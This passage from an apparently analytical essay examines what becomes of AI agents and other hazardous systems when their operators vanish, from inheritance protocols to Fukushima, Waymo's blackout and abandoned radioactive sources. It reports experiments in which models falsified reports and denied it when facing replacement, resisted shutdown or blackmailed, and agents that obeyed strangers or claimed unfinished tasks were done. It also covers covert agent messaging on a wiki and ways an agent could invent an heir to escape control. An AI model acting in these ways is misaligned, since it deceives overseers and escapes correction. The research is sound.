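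This rule protects the agent better than the people it serves. If the disabled son needed $5,000 for an urgent operation, a human trustee could take it from the $120,000, but the agent would have to refuse.

A dormant agent can start again because anyone may add money at any time. If the company that runs the agent's computer disappears, anyone who holds the agent's memories can restart it elsewhere, with fresh proof of which code is running. The reward for doing this grows until someone does it. The agent can therefore survive both its owner's death and its host's collapse. But the reward is for restarting the agent, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone who does so 30 years later will check whether its instructions still make sense.

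No relative, court or company can overrule the agent except through a termination method the owner chose in advance, such as a vote of descendants. Hu and Long recognize the danger in this. Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A faithful agent would have done so, but Brod refused, which is why readers have *The Trial*.

Nobody has activated such an agent for a dead person, and the early interviews only modestly support the argument from duty. One participant wanted the agent to keep repaying people the participant had wronged, but another wanted it to retouch their social-media photos forever.

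### Agents that lose their owners

Hu's other design, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, deals with agents whose owners made no plans. It calls them "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild, because they keep the abilities people gave them but nobody controls them. The owner may have died or lost the key that controls the agent, or may have been an online collective whose members gradually left. The blockchain doesn't record the change, so the agent keeps trading.

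The agent has lost its owner's attention. No set of instructions covers every situation, and a living owner fills the gaps by noticing when the agent goes wrong and correcting it. Once the owner is gone, nobody notices or corrects the errors, and they build up as the agent gathers memories, changes its own settings or moves to a new model.

In a market, abandoned agents last only if they cover their costs, whether or not they do so honestly. Suppose 100 such agents each hold $1,000 and spend $100 a month on computing. Ninety earn $60 a month honestly, and ten earn $120 by misleading customers. The honest agents run out of money after 25 months, leaving only the ten misleading ones, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

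Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, offers some evidence of drift. Its agents hold their own money, issue digital tokens to pay for computing and create successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, their views diverged through exposure to social media alone. But Spore.fun's designers built it to study evolution, so an agent that only pays for its own computing may drift much less.

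The paper considers terminating the agent, setting it free, or letting somebody inherit it. It proposes inheritance and presents the rules as a fictional technical standard from 2035. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. After the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a common pool under collective control. Each step is meant to ensure that somebody again watches the agent, corrects it and answers for the harm it does.

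The paper then describes ways to get around its own rules. A thief can bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone who has a dead owner's keys can hide the death and keep the profits. An agent can invent a human heir and in effect inherit itself. Stricter checks on deaths and identities help, but they also make a fake identity more valuable. Nothing forces an agent's creator to adopt the standard, either. If the creator doesn't, control would fall to outsiders, such as currency issuers that can freeze the agent's funds and services that can refuse its requests.

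Most of these attacks depend on strangers having to prove their identity to a blockchain. An ordinary company can avoid that by naming an heir it already knows. The triage supplier's contract could make the hospital the heir to the booking agent, giving it control of the agent's server and patient list. The hospital could then correct the list or shut the agent down, if it had staff with the time and skill. It would also need a right to refuse the inheritance, which the fictional standard leaves unsettled.

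The first design protects the agent from interference, while the second requires that somebody be able to interfere. The argument from duty supports the second. The disabled son needs his rent paid, and a guardian who can amend the agent's instructions does not prevent that. An owner needs an agent that nobody can overrule only if they distrust every possible successor.

### How models behave when shutdown threatens

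An heir may take months to appear, and until then the outcome depends on how the agent behaves on its own. The closest experiments test how models behave when threatened with shutdown. The broadest of these is *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, March 2026).

Lu and colleagues first had four models act as a company's financial manager for five simulated years, running each model five times. The instructions warned each model that the board would replace it after consecutive losses, and added that nobody would monitor its work on the raw data. The company made money for two years and lost money for three. None of the reports from the profitable years was false. In the three loss-making years, the models falsified 7, 10 and 14 of the 20 reports, and often altered the underlying data as well. When a user later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them.

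Lu and colleagues then built a larger test of 1,000 written dilemmas, one for each possible combination of 20 fields, ten roles for the AI and five crises. One of the crises is the bankruptcy of the host organization, which accounts for 200 cases. In one sample dilemma, a company is short of investment, and its agent can either report the losses honestly, which may close the company and shut the agent down, or alter some figures to attract investors.

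The test asks a model to choose twice, once with reasons that users will see and once with "inner thoughts" that supposedly nobody will see. Results for seven of the 20 models show how far the two choices can differ.

| Model | Risky choice shown to users | Risky choice in "inner thoughts" | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
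| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Eight of the 20 models made the risky choice in their "inner thoughts" more than half the time. Low rates are harder to interpret, because several of the models with the lowest rates mostly refused to answer. These figures combine all five crises, so they do not show whether a host's bankruptcy leads to more misconduct than the other four. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

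The results fit earlier work. Lu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Lynch and colleagues in which models resorted to blackmail when they faced such threats, and one by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which models resisted being shut down. They suggest that training may be one cause of the resistance, because it rewards models for completing tasks, which they cannot do once shut down.

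That explanation matters for an agent with a permanent duty. Lu and colleagues added a few sentences to the dilemmas, telling the model that its mission was the most important thing and that it could no longer help anyone once shut down. Qwen3-8B, a small model, then made risky choices 46% of the time, up from 8%. The rate rose much less in the two other small models they tested, from 4% to 10% and from 6% to 14%. A will that requires an agent to look after somebody forever could have a similar effect. It would be wise to add that the agent may stop, and whom it should tell first.

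### Staged threats and absent owners

There are good reasons to doubt that real agents would misbehave this often. The opening of the written test describes it as a "scenario simulation", which reveals that the situation is invented. Asking for secret thoughts also encourages a model to write a character with something to hide. When Lu and colleagues asked for a single choice instead, Llama 3.1 8B chose the risky option 4% of the time, compared with 46% in its "inner thoughts".

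Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a related objection to staged hacking tests in Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her objection applies less well to the financial manager, which was never told to falsify anything. But it was told that it could get away with doing so, and the test had no group of agents that faced losses but not dismissal. Some agents may therefore have filed false reports to please the board, although the models repeatedly mention keeping the job in the published samples of their reasoning.

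A more basic problem is that the operators in these cases were threatened but still present. The financial manager had a board to deceive, and the agent in the bankruptcy dilemma had a chance to save its company. An agent whose owner has vanished has nobody to impress or bargain with, and it may face no threat until its money runs low.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives a better idea of what might go wrong in that case. In February 2026 they ran six agents around the clock on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, persistent memory and few restrictions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even after an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered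 the same messages repeatedly until people refined the instruction over several days.

The agents also obeyed people who did not own them. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. These agents had owners who could step in, and the researchers had ignored the software's security advice, so the study cannot show how often such failures occur. Still, it suggests that an abandoned agent may be more likely to stall, repeat itself or fall under a stranger's control than to fight for its survival. Newer models may need less guidance, which would make stalling less likely but would not make it safer for them to follow strangers' orders.

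Researchers could test the effect of an owner's absence directly by varying it separately from the threat of shutdown. They could divide agents into four groups and give each agent a year's worth of simulated care duties. In two groups the owner would answer messages, and in the other two the owner would fall silent without explanation. One group of each kind would also learn that its account was about to close. Partway through, an instruction would go out of date, a stranger would claim to be the heir, and a permit would near expiry. The researchers would record whether each agent kept paying the bills, contacted a named deputy, refused the stranger and let the permit lapse.

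If the operator's absence raised the rate of serious misconduct from 5% to 15%, the researchers would need about 140 runs in each of the four groups, or 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. All runs would use copies of real services so that no outsider gets hurt. Agents might still recognize the test. An operator could check this by having its staff ignore one of its real agents for a week while secretly monitoring it. Neither method would detect drift that takes years.

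### Finding out who owns an agent

Nobody can inherit an agent, correct it or be held liable for it unless someone knows whose it is. Events in 2026 showed that this can be hard to find out, even when the owner is a large company still in business.

In early September, Reuters reported researchers' findings that thousands of agents had used a neglected German wiki as a message board. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates that activity to between 24 May and 22 June. The agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about them for weeks.

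Volunteers then looked for more agent activity. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave his own agent the researchers' data and had it search for the odd names and phrases the wiki agents used. By 10 September his group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not see who ran the agents. They had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and nobody had independently confirmed much of what they found. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions about further sites that researchers had linked to its agents (*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, 2026).

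Without an owner's confirmation, investigators have to identify agents by how closely their activity resembles that of known agents. Cable and colleagues linked some further activity to OpenAI's known agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but they were less sure about similar traces from November 2025. This evidence gets weaker as more companies run agents on the same models, since agents with different owners may then behave alike.

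OpenAI could use its own records to settle questions that outsiders could not. By late September it had notified dozens of affected organizations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), and it expected the rest of its review to take significant time and resources. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, is more optimistic about outside investigation and describes the OpenAI-linked activity as fully traceable through public records, but that was in late November, after OpenAI had acknowledged its part and many people had spent weeks searching. A small company's forgotten agent would attract far less effort.

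A collapse would also destroy the best evidence. If the wiki agents' operator had failed on 24 May and AWS had suspended its account that day, AWS would have erased the company's logs by late August under its timetable. The first reports appeared after that, and nobody would have been left to confirm or deny them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a permanent record of each agent and its owner. Once the operator is gone, that record would help only if someone else had kept a copy. It should also name a successor to the owner, and the agent should give its record number to every service it uses. A volunteer editor at a wiki could then look up whom to contact about an agent, and a bank could refuse any agent whose owner and successor had both stopped answering.

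## Does stopping do more harm than continuing?

A bank that refuses an abandoned agent's payments may block a fraudulent invoice or a disabled man's rent. People who favour expiring permits tend to have in mind systems that pay fraudulent invoices, while people who favour continuity tend to think of systems that pay someone's rent, so the two groups disagree less than it seems.

A program that drafts letters stays safe once it is off, even if everyone who ran it has gone, because it needs no power, staff or money to remain that way. Other systems stay safe after a shutdown only while somebody looks after them. The best-documented examples come from nuclear power and the chemical industry.

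### Heat after a reactor shuts down

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive, and they go on giving off heat after the splitting stops. No switch can turn off this *decay heat*. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out a simple approximation in the 1940s:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066[t^(−0.2) − (t+T)^(−0.2)]

P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power and P is the decay heat. T is how long the reactor ran and t is how long ago it shut down, both in seconds. The term t^(−0.2) halves only when t grows 32-fold, so the heat falls quickly in the first hours and then slowly. The other term accounts for the running time, since a longer run builds up more long-lived fragments.

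The table applies the formula to a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts (MW) that has run for a year. The last column shows how much water at boiling point the heat could turn to steam.

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 51 tonnes |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 23 tonnes |
| 1 week | 7.6 MW | 12 tonnes |
| 30 days | 4.2 MW | 7 tonnes |
| 1 year | 0.8 MW | 1.3 tonnes |
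| 4 years | 0.2 MW | 0.3 tonnes |

The formula works best for the first 100 days, so the last two rows are rougher than the others.

Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the plant needed electricity to cool it. The earthquake cut the outside power, and diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with batteries and electrical equipment. Reactor 1, which produced 1,380 MW of heat at full power, was still producing about 15 MW, and its fuel began to melt that evening. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam delayed melting for about a day and a half at reactor 3 and three days at reactor 2.

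Reactors 5 and 6 at the same site survived. They had been shut down for inspection for months, so they were producing much less heat, and one air-cooled generator was above the flood. Operators used it to power both reactors.

### Eleven days on diesel at Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear plant, has had far more time to cool than Fukushima had. Its six reactors, each about the size of the one in the table, have all been off for at least four years. But Russian forces have held the plant since March 2022, it stands on the front line, and a single power line now connects it to the grid. *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the plant has lost outside power 28 times during the war. The latest outage lasted from 25 November to 5 December 2026.

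Four of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically on 25 November. To save diesel, staff shut two of them down and turned off the site's heating. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), they also stopped every pump that removes heat from the reactors and ran cooling pumps only for the spent-fuel pools at two units. The water warmed slowly and stayed within normal limits, so staff only had to restart the pumps occasionally, which would not have been enough for a reactor shut down the day before.

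The margin was still thin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. Technicians finished the repair on the eleventh day of the outage, after the IAEA arranged a local ceasefire so they could reach the line.

An earlier outage began on 20 August and lasted 18 days. Fighting had already postponed a diesel delivery planned for May. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) quotes the agency's head warning that the plant could lose all power within about ten days. Several dozen tonnes of diesel arrived from nearby stores, and another ceasefire allowed a repair. The plant was drawing 11 MW once reconnected, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again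 After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reports another loss of outside power on 8 November.

*Nuclear safety risk grows* (Zoria, 2026) relays claims from Ukrainian intelligence that Russia lacks staff as well as diesel at the plant. Ukraine is a party to the war, so the claim about staff needs confirmation, but the IAEA is also worried about diesel.

Because the reactors were shut down years ago, there are now days or longer to make a repair instead of hours, but somebody still has to bring fuel and mend the line. An AI operator that expects trouble can gain time in a similar way by using the staff it still has to cut back whatever will need care later.

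### The chemicals at Crosby

Arkema's plant at Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they are kept cold. In August 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey knocked out the plant's main power, backup power and refrigerated warehouses. Staff moved the peroxides into standby refrigerated trailers, but the water disabled those too and eventually forced everyone to leave.

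CSB's *Arkema Inc. Chemical Plant Fire*, from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that the refrigeration failed on 29 August, the authorities evacuated everyone within 1.5 miles the next day, and the warming peroxides caught fire on 31 August. Officials deliberately set fire to the remaining trailers on 3 September and lifted the evacuation a day later. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxides (about 160 tonnes) burned, according to AIHA's *CSB*, a professional association's article on the investigation.

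The Texas Tribune (2018) reports that Arkema's insurer flagged the flood risk in 2016, but long-serving employees could not remember water more than two feet deep, so the company did not consider that a flood might disable its safety systems. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, concludes that such plants may need several independent layers of protection. Arkema had several layers, but they all depended on the site staying reasonably dry.

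The deliberate fire is a useful precedent. Nobody could keep the trailers cold any longer, so officials chose to burn them while the neighbours were away. A plan can include a controlled ending like this from the start. For example, Arkema could have sent its most unstable stock elsewhere as soon as forecasters predicted a hurricane.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Stopping an AI system can do harm when it controls a vehicle, because a stopped car can block a street. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. Someone had to come and move at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

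Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars sat waiting for answers. Waymo had chosen the confirmation rule out of caution when its fleet was small.

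A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. At 1,100 requests an hour, the cars barely wait. At 1,800, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and after two hours a car that requests help has to wait another hour. Stopping to request help is a sensible safe state when one car can't handle a situation, but it fails when the same event affects the whole fleet, and it would fail completely if the remote workers had just lost their jobs.

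Waymo's operator survived the blackout and could collect its cars. If it hadn't survived, the city would have had to collect them. Ten tow trucks that each clear two cars an hour could move 63 cars in a little over three hours, but 1,500 cars would take them about three days.

Waymo then sent its fleet updates to help the cars recognize a regional power cut and cross junctions more decisively. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this was enough, because at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Its cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July, and the mayor then asked California for tighter rules on major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F.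 Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews.

Stopping early seems to work better, since a car already in its depot can't block an ambulance. On 18 November 2026, Waymo tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two stranded cars, one of which blocked a flooded junction. Flooded streets are a different problem from dark traffic lights, so the comparison with 1,500 cars is only suggestive.

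### People who still had the product

Some people cannot switch to another supplier, most clearly those who depend on a device inside their body. Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited artificial vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which drove 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the implant. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

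The implants kept working that day because they did not depend on the company's computers. But the magazine IEEE Spectrum found in 2022 that users whose equipment broke had to find spare parts themselves. When one patient needed an MRI scan, his doctors could not get an answer from the company. Switching the system off would have prevented no harm to these users. They needed parts, repair instructions and a document describing the implant for radiologists.

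Embodied, another American company, sold Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children. In December 2024 it announced it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so parents faced having to explain to a child why an undamaged robot would stop talking. Embodied later offered an update that let owners connect the robot to software on their own computer, which helped families who had some technical skill and installed it in time.

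Keeping Moxie's servers on with nobody in charge would also have been risky, because a child may tell a companion robot about abuse or thoughts of suicide, and somebody has to maintain the part of the system that responds. After the company closed, the best outcome was probably to end the open-ended conversations, keep the games and stories that can run on the robot itself, and let parents decide whether to connect it to anything else.

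### What remains after the switch-off

Even a clean shutdown does not return an organization to where it was before it adopted the system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives this problem a name. *AI debris* is whatever an AI system leaves behind in an institution that still affects its decisions, its abilities or people's trust in it. Frimpong lists six kinds, and three of them bear directly on how much harm a sudden stop does:

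- Lost skill. Staff who relied on the system can no longer do the job well without it.
- Altered workflows. The organization's procedures still assume that the system's output will arrive.
- Contaminated records. The system's old scores and labels stay in the files, where people treat them as facts.

If nurses are out of practice at sorting patients themselves, the hospital could manage without the triage model for much less time than it planned. Its ten-day limit assumes that nurses sort each patient in five minutes, which adds 12 hours of work a day. If they need eight minutes, the extra work doubles, and they do ten days' worth of it in five days. New nurses who have never worked without the model might take longer still.

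Errors that a model leaves in records can cause harm later. Suppose the triage model tended to underrate the urgency of elderly patients with infections. Its scores would stay in their notes, and a replacement trained on those notes could learn the same mistake. The hospital can reduce this risk by marking which entries came from the model.

There is less evidence for these three effects than the name suggests. Frimpong's documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims, with dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, and official reports that year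 showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

This case is strong evidence that families suffered lasting harm, that people lost trust, and that nobody had settled who was responsible. It does not show that officials had forgotten how to judge a claim, that their procedures still depended on the algorithm, or that its labels had made later records unreliable. Because the harm came from running the system, the case mainly supports stopping it sooner.

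The Amazon case concerns the relevant effects but offers almost no evidence of them. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental tool that gave job applicants one to five stars, then dropped the project. The tool had learned from ten years of mostly male hires, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". It may have changed how recruiters read résumés, but nobody outside the company audited it, and Frimpong says that any lasting influence is an inference. Older research on automation, which Frimpong cites, does support the general worry that people who no longer do a task routinely are badly prepared to take it over in an emergency.

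Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawing a system includes saving its past decisions, testing whether staff can do the work unaided, and naming somebody responsible for whatever remains. Frimpong expects few organizations to document their own failures voluntarily and would have large buyers or regulators require it. When the supplier has collapsed, the customer has to carry out much of the checklist. The hospital would need to copy the model's past suggestions before the cloud company deletes the supplier's account.

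### A test for choosing the safe state

These cases suggest a way to choose what a system should do when its operator disappears. The planner lists the states the system could be left in, such as off, parked, providing limited service, or running unattended, and then checks each one.

1. List everything the state will need afterwards, including power, people, network connections and money. Cross out whatever the collapse would take away.
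2. If the state needs something on the crossed-out list, estimate how long it can wait and how long help would take in a bad case. Reject the state if help could come too late.
3. Repeat the check on the assumption that every copy of the system enters the state at the same moment.
4. Of the states that remain, choose the one that does the least total harm before somebody can take over.

The Fukushima shutdown fails the second check because it relied on flood-prone generators. Arkema's trailers also fail it. Waymo's rule of stopping to ask for help passes for a single car but fails the third check. The triage model passes all three if the nurses can cope until the hospital finds a replacement, so the decision depends on the fourth step.

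That step need not be a simple choice between stopping and continuing. Let s be the daily harm if the system is off, and let c(t) be the daily harm if it has run unattended for t days. Running is better as long as c(t) is less than s, and stopping is better afterwards. Suppose the hospital has a copy of the triage model on its own machine. Stopping it costs 12 hours of nurses' time a day, or $600 at $50 an hour. Suppose that errors cost $100 a day when the supplier disappears, and that the figure rises by $20 a day because nobody updates the model as treatments and patients change. Then

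c(t) = 100 + 20t

and it reaches $600 on day 25. If a replacement takes 60 days to arrive, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Total harm over 60 days |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | $36,000 |
| Run unattended throughout | $42,000 |
| Run for 25 days, then stop | $29,750 |

A permit that expires after 25 days would stop the model at the best time without anyone having to remember the date. But the best time depends heavily on how fast the cost of errors grows. If it rises by $100 a day instead of $20, the hospital should stop the model after five days. Money is also a poor measure of the harm from a missed heart attack, so a hospital might reasonably stop earlier than the calculated date.

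If an unattended system could do something irreversible, c(t) may exceed s from the first hour. An agent that can empty a bank account should stop immediately unless somebody has capped its spending. The table lists a plausible choice for several systems.

| System | What people need if it stops | Reasonable choice when the operator disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-drafting program | Another way to write letters | Stop at once |
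| Hospital triage model | Nurses who can still sort patients | Run for a limited time, then stop |
| Appointment-booking agent | Staff to phone patients | Stop new bookings and give the hospital the list |
| Robotaxi | A clear road | Leave the traffic lane without waiting for approval, then park |
| Child's companion robot | An explanation, and something that still works | End open conversation and keep the stored games |
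| Retinal implant | Spare parts and medical records | Keep running and release the repair information |

If the triage model runs on rented computers, keeping it going also costs money, so this choice needs funding set aside in advance, just as an orderly exit does.

### Drills that would fill the gaps

Hardly anyone has measured the quantities in this test. The hospital could start with a planned shift in which nurses sort patients without the model. Another nurse would watch the model's suggestions and step in if the nurse sorting patients missed someone critically ill. About 80 patients arrive in eight hours. If sorting times typically vary by three minutes either way, one shift would give the average time to within about 40 seconds, which is enough to tell five minutes from eight. A slow decline in skill is harder to detect, because reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 minutes would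 take about 580 patients, or seven to eight shifts, in each period the hospital compares.

A different drill would measure how quickly an abandoned model gets worse. The hospital could keep a frozen copy that receives no corrections and run it every day on new patients' notes, without showing anyone its suggestions. After one, four and twelve weeks, staff would compare the suggestions of both the frozen and live versions with what doctors later found. The growing difference in accuracy between the two is the part of c(t) that comes from neglect. The drill would cost little and put no patient at risk.

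Robotaxi companies need larger drills. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a news story carried by LexisNexis that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could make the traffic lights, the phone network and many of the remote workers unavailable at the same time. A company could rehearse this in simulation and then with a few dozen cars on closed roads. It should report how many cars left the traffic lanes within five minutes without help and how many needed a tow truck.

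Removing several supports at once matters in any such drill. If Arkema had tested its backup power and its trailers separately on a dry day, both might have passed. After the fire, CSB recommended that the company set requirements to ensure that backup power and other critical safeguards work during floods and hurricanes.

Makers of implants and home robots could run a simple drill by cutting one test device off from the company for a month and giving its documents to a clinic or repair shop that has never dealt with its maker. If the clinic can't find out whether a patient with the implant can safely have an MRI scan, the company can add the missing information while it still employs someone who knows the answer.

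## Can any custodian be relied on?

A custodian of dangerous model weights must refuse almost everyone who asks for them, perhaps for decades, on behalf of a company that may no longer exist, whereas a company can give an implant's repair documents to any clinic that asks. Nobody has done this for long enough to show whether it works. The best evidence comes from other hazards whose owners left, such as radioactive sources, explosives, chemical waste and files of personal data. For each, it helps to ask who left, who knew about the danger, who had the authority to act, and what happened.

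### A clinic that moved out

In December 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to a new building. It took one treatment machine and left behind another, which contained radioactive caesium-137. The owners said they were short of money and would fetch the machine when their finances improved, according to Justiça Federal's *Sentença nº 720/92* (1992), the judgment in the criminal case that followed. The clinic's licence required it to notify the nuclear regulator of the move, but IAEA's *Radiation sources* reports that it did not.

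The old building was the subject of a property dispute. According to the indictment by Ministério Público Federal (1987), Brazil's federal prosecution service, a charity hospital had sold the land to a state welfare institute, which pressed the clinic to leave. In May 1987 a former partner in the clinic sent workers to remove the roof tiles, doors and windows. Police stopped him from keeping the materials, but anyone could now enter the building.

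The three doctors who owned the clinic knew the machine was there and worked about 100 metres away. Their physicist, who was responsible for its safety, went back for spare parts in June 1987, found the machine partly dismantled in a ruin, and did nothing more about it. The owners argued that the welfare institute was guarding the site. Ministério Público Federal (1989) answered in its closing arguments that the site had no guards and that the institute did not know the machine existed. Two court officers had gone inside that April and certified that the building was abandoned and empty.

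The regulator could have ordered the machine's removal, and both the federal and state governments had the power to inspect it. *Césio 137* (2017), an article from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), describes a ruling that made the two governments jointly liable for failing to inspect it. A lower court had found that the accident would not have happened if the regulator had told the state health department what to do with the machine.

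On 13 September 1987, two scavengers took part of the machine, broke it open and sold the pieces to a scrap dealer. He noticed that the powder inside glowed blue and shared it with friends and relatives. Four people died. Officials checked about 112,000 people, found 249 contaminated, and removed 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The judge convicted the doctors and the physicist of negligent homicide, and said that nothing would have happened if they had moved the unused machine to the new clinic.

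The *Midlantic* ruling might have stopped an American bankruptcy trustee from leaving such a machine behind, but this clinic was not bankrupt and was still treating patients nearby. An operator that survives can neglect an old hazard as easily as one that fails, especially once the hazard is no longer useful and costs money to move. A retired model that nobody wants to run could be neglected in the same way.

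### Generators left in the Georgian forest

In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers installed eight small generators, each powered by the heat of radioactive strontium-90, to run a radio link between two hydroelectric sites in the mountains of Georgia. Construction at one of the sites later stopped, the link was no longer needed, and nobody kept supervising the generators. By the end of the 1990s, someone had taken them apart and left the radioactive sources exposed, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014).

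On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia were gathering firewood when they found two hot metal cylinders on a forest path. The snow around the cylinders had melted. The men spent the night beside them for warmth, and within hours they were vomiting. One died in 2004 after more than two years of treatment, and another needed over a year of hospital care in France.

Unlike the owners in Goiânia, the people who knew about these generators had no successor to tell. The new Georgian state had authority over the forest, but it had to discover the hazard before it could act. The cylinders also had no clear warning labels, and the IAEA names both this and their abandonment as causes of the accident.

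Recovering two cylinders took a 5.5-tonne lead container, 26 trained soldiers, a dozen vehicles and a month of failed or delayed attempts in winter weather. The radiation one metre from the cylinders was 0.6 sieverts an hour, and the planners allowed each worker a dose of 0.02 sieverts, so each person could work at that distance for two minutes.

Searchers had found only six of the eight sources when the IAEA published its report. IAEA (2002) also counted more than 280 abandoned sources that Georgia had recovered since the mid-1990s, some of them on former Soviet bases. At Lilo, 11 people received high doses over a long period from sealed sources that a previous owner had left behind (IAEA, *The Radiological Accident in Lilo*, 2000).

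### The cargo in hangar 12

The cargo ship *Rhosus* reached Beirut in November 2013 with 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer also used in explosives. The ship was unseaworthy and had unpaid debts, so Lebanese authorities impounded it. In October 2014 the cargo went into hangar 12 at the port.

It is still hard to say who abandoned the ship and its cargo. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) describes competing accounts of who owned the ship. The cargo belonged to a shell company whose real owner was unknown.

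Many officials knew about the cargo. Human Rights Watch reviewed correspondence among customs, the port, the army, the courts and the security services, and found that warnings eventually reached the prime minister and the president. Customs officers repeatedly asked judges to let them sell or re-export the material, but kept using a procedure that the judges had told them was wrong. Legal experts said that customs could have auctioned or disposed of it without a judge's order. When asked, the army said it did not need the material. A former interior minister and the head of one security agency said they had known about the cargo but that it was outside their jurisdiction.

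The ammonium nitrate exploded on 4 August 2020, killing 218 people, wounding 7,000 and causing damage that the World Bank estimated at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion. After almost six years of official custody, nobody had a reliable inventory of it. Some experts calculated that only 700 to 1,000 tons were left when it exploded, which would mean that much of the cargo had disappeared from the hangar, while others think most or all of it was still there.

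Beirut is the strongest evidence against relying on officials' awareness of a hazard to keep it safe. A register of hazards, like one for dangerous model weights, would have solved the problem in Georgia, where nobody knew what was in the forest, but it would have added little in Beirut, where no single official had both the power and the duty to remove the cargo.

### Waste that stayed for 40 years

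In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The Indian government counted more than 5,000 deaths. The plant closed, but its chemical waste remained. Union Carbide sold its stake in the subsidiary in 1994, and the state of Madhya Pradesh took back the land in 1998. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, says it never owned or ran the plant and is not responsible for the site.

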